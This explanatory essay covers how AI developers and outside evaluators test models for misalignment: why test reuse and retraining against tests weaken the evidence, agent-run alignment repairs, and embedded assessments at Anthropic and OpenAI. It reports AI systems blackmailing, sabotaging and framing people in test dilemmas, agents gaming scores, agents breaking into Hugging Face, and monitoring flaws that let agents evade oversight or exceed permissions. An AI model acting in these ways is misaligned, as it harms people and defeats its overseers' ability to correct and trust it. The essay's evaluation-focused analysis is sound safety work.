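An invented example shows where the extra error comes from. A program guesses at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, so its true score is 50%. Someone who prepares 1,000 random answer sheets in advance and reports the best one can expect a score of about 55%. Someone who sees each sheet's total score, but never the answer key, can do much better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below half and then taking a majority vote of all the sheets on each item. The combined sheet will score about 79% on this test, though its true score is still 50%, because the method does no better than guessing on new items.

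Engineers do a milder version of this when they keep a training change because a safety score rose, or drop one because the score fell. For this reason, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) calls the assumption behind the smaller error unrealistic. Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that a benchmark may eventually become unreliable if a company repeatedly uses it to check improvements.

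Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a remedy that limits how much each use of a test reveals. Analysts can do what they like with the training data, but only a program has access to the held-out data. When a result on the training data also holds on the held-out data, the program only confirms it. When the two disagree, the program returns a figure with random noise added. Confirmations reveal so little that the program can give an enormous number of them. The number of disagreements it can report is limited, but that limit grows with the square of *n*, the size of the test, so doubling the test quadruples the limit. With ordinary reuse, according to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a test can support grows only in proportion to *n*.

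Adding noise helps less with agent tests, which often have only dozens of tasks. The noise needed to protect such a small test could hide the difference an evaluator is looking for. The guarantee also covers only cases from the same source as the test items, and safety evaluators usually worry about other cases too.

Reusing a test has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Contestants repeatedly checked their models against one test, and a second test, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting, in which good scores on the first test disappear on the second. This should reassure a developer that uses a safety score only to choose between versions of a model. But the contestants saw scores without the answers,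 and a developer that reads the failed cases and trains on them gets far more information from the test.

### Discarding bad models or retraining them

The value of a pass also depends on what the developer does with models that fail. In an invented example, a developer has 100 models, 20 of which are bad. Its test catches 18 of the bad ones and passes the other 82 models.

If the developer discards the 18 failures, it releases 82 models, of which 2 are bad (2.4%).

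Now suppose the developer retrains the 18 failing models until they pass. The training fixes half of them, and the other half only learn to pass. The developer releases all 100 models, and 11 are bad: the 2 that the test missed and the 9 that learned to pass. That is better than the 20 bad models it would have released without testing. But a model that passes now has an 11% chance of being bad, up from 2.4% before the retraining, and running the test again won't find any of the 11.

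If the training cures a share *c* of the failures, then

bad models released = 2 + 18 × (1 − *c*)

| Share of failures cured | Bad models among the 100 released |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 25% | 15.5 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 75% | 6.5 |
| 90% | 3.8 |
| All | 2 |

If training cures none of the models that fail, the developer releases as many bad models as it would have without testing, and all of them now have a pass. To get the share of bad models down to the 2.4% it would reach by discarding failures, the developer has to cure nearly 98% of those failures. It can't use the same test to measure its cure rate, because cured and uncured models both pass.

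The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the same point with worse odds. It assumes that 90% of newly trained models are misaligned, and that the test gives the right verdict on 90% of models of either kind. If a developer keeps training new models until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer uses the test in training instead, the chance probably stays near 10%, because the post also assumes that a tiny change is enough to get a misaligned model through. The post compares this to finding a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. That works on people stopped in the street, but not if a poster has already announced the sentence and a £1 million prize, because anyone can look up the translation.

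Discarding models that fail a test works only if some of the developer's methods produce good models. One commenter on the post expected methods to succeed or fail together, in which case the developer might discard every model it trains. Discarding also helps little if the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

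Discarding models that fail is also expensive. In the first example, the developer would have to train about 122 models to get 100 that pass, though it could save much of the cost by repeating only the post-training. Developers therefore have a strong reason to repair a failing model instead, and the cure rate depends largely on what they train it on.

### Test items, similar cases and causes

The crudest way to get a model to pass a test is to train it on the test items. The developer then has to replace those items before the test is useful again, as after an accidental leak.

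Training a model on cases similar to a test can teach it more than training on the test itself, but it may learn only to recognize that kind of case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to pursue a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of test cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also explained the values behind its choice, and to about 1% with a larger set of these transcripts.

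However, training on imitations of the test did not reduce misbehavior on held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

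The third approach is to find out why the model fails and fix the cause. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In the tests, the model acted as an agent with tools, and it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Adding tools to the existing safety exercises helped, even though the exercises didn't require them.

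The best new training data was conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. Three million tokens of these lowered the failure rate as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases, and they also improved results on a broader audit. Because these conversations differed so much from the test, the better test score was good evidence of a wider change in the model's behavior.

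These are Anthropic's own results, mostly from its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Other attempts at broad repairs have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of similar documents faded as the tests became less like the training material. On agent tasks, models behaved about the same whether they were trained on aligned documents, misaligned documents or neither. The two companies used different models and methods, so both results may be right. But a developer that has addressed what it believes is the cause still has to test whether the repair works in other situations.

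Training a model directly on the test it failed is sometimes enough. If a single known trick gets past a model's refusals, Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train on that trick, because the fault extends little beyond what the test covers. They thought the blackmail scenarios, however, had revealed a much wider problem.

### Ten faults repaired by AI agents

If repairs are slow because researchers have to invent and try each one, AI agents might speed them up. But agents can try so many repairs that they might also make the tests less useful sooner. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied both possibilities. It first came out in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is narrower and fits the evidence better.

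The study covered ten faults in small models with public weights:

- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get around refusals)
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method and write the code. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the faulty model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores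 in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

They measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on just one benchmark scored zero overall.

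The agents saw their scores on these benchmarks but never the test items, and the researchers didn't tell them that a further, held-out benchmark existed. For all ten faults, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it less independent, so they ran a last check with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool they had not used to choose anything. The chosen methods reduced the faults in almost all of the Petri comparisons, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

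The researchers also asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the best human idea, according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

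The comparison favored the agents. The people submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison does show that automated attempts are cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, not counting the hardware for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

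The researchers found agents cheating to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent more determined to get a high score might hide its cheating better.

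In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to repair an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the checkpoint scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. Petri had been an independent check in the main experiment, but it wasn't one here because Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score.

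All of this depends on having good tests for the fault. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the repairs survive long further training on other tasks, and their agents had no target where no benchmark exists. For research that is harder to check, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, warns that automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave the developer confident in a model it had failed to align.

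### What Anthropic keeps out of training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) sets out how the company tried to protect its tests while training Claude Mythos Preview:

- It used the markers in public test sets, called canary strings, to filter those sets out of the training data.
- It did not build copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for use in training.
- It did not train the model directly against its alignment audits or the systems that monitor the model during training and use.
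- With two exceptions, it did not train the model against monitors that read its written reasoning or internal activity.

The last two rules exist partly because penalizing visible signs of misbehavior can hide the misbehavior instead of removing it. One of the exceptions was an accident. A technical error let the programs that assign rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of the episodes in one stage of training. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the models' reasoning. Outsiders would find it hard to discover such an error unless the company disclosed it.

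The rule against near-copies is also stricter than Anthropic's earlier practice, because the company had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test.

Anthropic still acts on what its audits and monitors find. For a simple fault, such as refusing harmless requests, it adds examples of the right behavior. For subtler faults, it says it changes the training only once it is confident it understands the cause. Working out how to fix the blackmail behavior took several months. Anthropic has deliberately left some behaviors alone, including the tendency to report wrongdoing to outsiders, because it hasn't done that analysis. The rule keeps the test valid, but in the meantime customers get a model with a known fault.

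### Separate tests for repair and for judgment

Developers can respond by using one test to guide repairs and another for the final judgment. Machine-learning researchers have long divided their data this way, and Anthropic describes a version with three parts. When an audit or monitor finds a problem, staff build a small fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to try out repairs. They take the training data from a third source that resembles neither the fixed test nor the audits and monitors, which they save for checking the result.

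A second test that the developer never uses for repairs solves much of the problem. In the invented example, retraining left 11 bad models among 100. If the second test also catches 90% of bad models and passes all the good ones, it will catch about 10 of the 11 and leave one bad model among 90. If it is so similar to the first test that it catches only half of the bad models, five or six will remain among about 94. The second test therefore has to differ from the first in more than its wording.

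The developer then has to decide what to do with the 10 models that fail. It can discard them and keep using the second test for final judgments. If it instead retrains them until they pass, the second test becomes another repair test, and the developer needs a third for the final judgment. Each round of repair either requires a new test or leaves the developer with weaker evidence.

New tests take money and time to build. The UK institute, for example, worked on one cyber range for five months. Splitting an existing test is cheaper, but the score on each part is less precise. If a developer splits 75 agent tasks into three sets of 25, the standard error of a score near 50% rises from about 6 percentage points to 10. Tools like Petri can generate new scenarios cheaply, but scenarios from one tool may share a style that a model can learn.

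A developer can't reserve every measure of good behavior for testing, either. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many rough measures of it. Measures differ in whether they are more useful for training or for testing, so the developer has to choose which to reserve. A sensible choice is to train on measures that are easy to replace and reserve the ones that are expensive to build.

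Keeping a test in reserve also limits what the testers can tell the engineers who fix the model. If the testers report only a pass or a fail, they preserve the test, but the engineers learn little about what went wrong. If they hand over full transcripts, the engineers can look for the cause, but they can also train the model on those cases. One compromise is to share everything from part of the test and only the overall result from the rest. The testers would then need enough tasks for both parts, and they would have to keep the second part hidden from the developer's engineers.

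## Giving outside evaluators access during development

Outside evaluators usually receive a model shortly before release, when the developer has little time left to change it. Some researchers want evaluators to start earlier and to work inside the company. In an embedded assessment, evaluators have nearly the same access as employees, so they can examine internal systems, read documents and question staff.

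### The case against testing only finished models

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) compares testing before release to crash tests for cars. Crash tests make sense because a car mainly endangers the people who use it, but a powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company.

According to METR, a model could cause harm before release if thieves stole its weights, an employee misused it, or an agent pursued a goal its developer never intended. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehavior to work out that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An evaluation in the weeks before release would have come after the damage. The breach shows that a model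 can cause harm before any customer has it, though it is not evidence about theft or misuse by employees.

The danger also depends on how the company uses the model. The same weights are riskier in a company that gives its agents broad permissions and ignores its alarms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. A small change to a setting could make the software misclassify an agent's activity, and the monitors would then probably never check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who only sent prompts to the model couldn't have found it, because the flaw was in the monitoring system.

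Late findings are harder to act on. For example, Anthropic's last-minute training against escape attempts in Claude Opus 4 had little effect. METR adds that even if a company withdraws a model from sale or stops its staff from using it, somebody could still steal its weights. It therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before they train it, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests testing whenever a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks.

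Finding a fault early helps most when the fault is behavior that a model picks up in training. It helps less with some other faults, such as the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI repaired within a day and could have repaired just as quickly after release. METR still considers tests before release necessary and wants companies to continue them.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness means evaluators need to see more than a model's answers, including its inner workings. It also wants outsiders to review training runs. A developer may be unable to prove a claim about its training without publishing secrets, but an independent group could examine the confidential material and report only its conclusion.

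Apollo Research concedes that developers will always know their own training runs better than outsiders can. But it argues that spotting a scheming model takes different skills from building a useful one, and that one specialist group could apply those skills at several companies. Apollo says this works only if outside reviews become normal practice, since working with one cooperative developer wouldn't justify building up the expertise.

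### Does voluntary access explain the short tests?

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because companies grant access voluntarily. A company can refuse an evaluator who asks for more.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits this explanation. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public summary. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators into their companies, and both companies endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. But as of October 5, both were still seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions.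 OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, but not to approve the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators. No rule had changed in between, so the evaluators' terms depended on what the company was willing to offer.

But voluntary access isn't always short or shallow. The UK institute worked with OpenAI for months in 2025, and METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026. So Chan's explanation accounts better for evaluators' weak bargaining position than for the length of any particular test. Release schedules and a shortage of qualified evaluators also limit testing. A law that required outside tests without setting a minimum period might fix neither problem.

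### The first assessments inside the companies

In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, including the misclassification flaw. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of an advanced AI developer's internal systems. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider pilot that METR was running at the time with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risks from agents used inside the four companies over a set month, instead of waiting for a release.

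METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They found ways agents might avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions.

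OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary in October. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the patches, so the feedback loop still lacked a retest.

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps in this material, and OpenAI twice invited them back. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from agents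 that had used the main message board where the attack was organized. The researchers then looked for the agents that had written 100 random messages from the board, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity there.

The outside evaluators still had large gaps in their access. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so they couldn't question it or test whether it would repeat the behavior. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from its staff. The agreed scope also excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the safeguards had worked, and what OpenAI planned to do next. The evaluators could therefore establish what the agents had done and how they had reasoned about it, but OpenAI's staff had to find the cause and choose the fix.

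The amount of text was another obstacle, because the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, one person would need roughly 160 working years to read them. The researchers instead used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. This took about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

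These AI analysts were poor substitutes for people. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the summary didn't make clear that the agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the analysts were misleading them, though they caught no analyst lying. The researchers believed a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of three people could have covered the material in six days without AI help.

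OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions described in the report. They also admitted worrying that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but their admission that this worry affected the report is direct evidence for part of Chan's argument.

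### What the companies promised and what they agreed to

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can publish without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages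 its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's.

| Company and assessor | Subject | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
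| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| OpenAI: Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
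| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Not announced | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved staff | No public results about internal-only models |
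| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

These details come partly from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo has the most precise assignment. It will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. All of these questions except the one about strong tests require records that evaluators wouldn't get with a finished model.

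Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers wouldn't know what information was missing.

OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a broader test of monitoring. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would learn how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions, which outsiders have rarely been able to see.

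### Does OpenAI's program keep Altman's promise?

Critics quickly pointed out that the evaluators had less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

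Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than what METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these limits appear in the announcements themselves. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

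Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance, but they know how the company deals with evaluators. Their dismissal may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

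In its announcement, OpenAI says the limits balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The company ties the program to its commitments under the White House accord, which are looser than Altman's pledge.

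The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but not why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, or less than Anthropic had given METR a month earlier. Confidentiality is a better reason, but Anthropic has trade secrets too. Based on the public record, the critics are right that OpenAI hasn't yet kept the September promise.

The agreements can still be useful. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with fewer than four for the Hugging Face investigation. A team with a few precise questions and that much time may learn more about those questions than a team with unrestricted access.

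Anthropic is also creating three tiers of access, with METR the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and the company says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterward. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

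### A design for continuous assessment

In September, Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research organization GovAI, published a more ambitious design. They set out seven choices a company and its evaluators have to make: what to examine, how to gather information, how long the work lasts, when it happens, what terms govern it, what the public learns, and who hears about serious problems.

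The evaluators would begin with three subjects, all related to AI use inside the company. They would check whether monitors cover the important activity of internal agents and whether staff respond properly to the alarms. They would try to get around the limits on what agents can do. They would also test models for deception and similar behavior throughout development. They would get the same access as employees who do comparable work, and the company could refuse a request only if it gave them a specific reason.

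Evaluators would work inside the company continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. They wouldn't need to negotiate a contract or learn the company's systems before each test, and they could check a fix as soon as the engineers had made it. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, so the latest report would be about six weeks old on average, though the company would hear of problems sooner.

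Each report would include the evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the company hadn't yet addressed. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text and state whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

The most useful part of the design may be its procedure for responding to findings. A named senior employee would be accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would then publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, along with a plan, and report its progress. As the practice matures, evaluators would take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body.

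There is some evidence that an oversight body can make a difference. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's oversight committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The committee's requests for more information had delayed other models. The group points out that the public doesn't know when or why this happened, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays led to fixes.

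If a company published its response to the findings, outsiders could count how many it accepted, rejected or left open, though the company wouldn't have to fix anything. But Charnock and colleagues also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. A company could use such a clause to suppress the reports the design is meant to make public.

### Secrets, staff and independence

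Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. They can reduce this risk by escorting evaluators, having them work on company-owned devices and requiring a waiting period before they join a rival. Charnock and colleagues note that employees often face no such waiting period, so a well-vetted evaluator might be less of a risk than an engineer who resigns. Remote testing has security problems too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A computer that never leaves the developer's office is harder to attack in this way.

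Secrets are harder to protect in the published report, because the evidence for a risk may itself be valuable. In a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on November 5, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

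Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is serious, but outsiders can't evaluate it without seeing the redacted material. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public. McCandlish said this study was separate from the embedded program, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will treat reports under the new terms.

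Embedded work also takes up scarce staff time. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the Hugging Face investigators in some depth during an unusually busy period. The burden on evaluators is probably heavier, because few organizations can do this work, and people who spend months in one company can't test other companies' models. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will struggle just to keep up with its documents. His firm sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it.

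Money can relieve the staff shortage only slowly. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still has to find and train people. An assessment that prevented one incident like the Hugging Face breach could justify a lot of staff time, since OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research after that breach.

The most difficult problem is the evaluators' independence. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Goodfire's position is especially awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and, according to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Refusing payment, as METR does, removes one source of pressure, but the evaluator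 still depends on the developer for access. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

### What the law requires

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, with exceptions, including one for "similarly safe" models.

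The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but the companies can do those assessments themselves.

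The White House accord of September 29 provides for independent checks but doesn't specify how to carry them out. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

None of these rules requires a developer to fix a particular fault because an outside evaluator found it. The Code comes closest. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead, so a serious finding could force a company to add safeguards or wait. But the company makes that decision itself, and it can disagree with the evaluator about how serious the finding is. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. A company could follow its published framework fully and pass the audit without fixing a fault its evaluators had reported.
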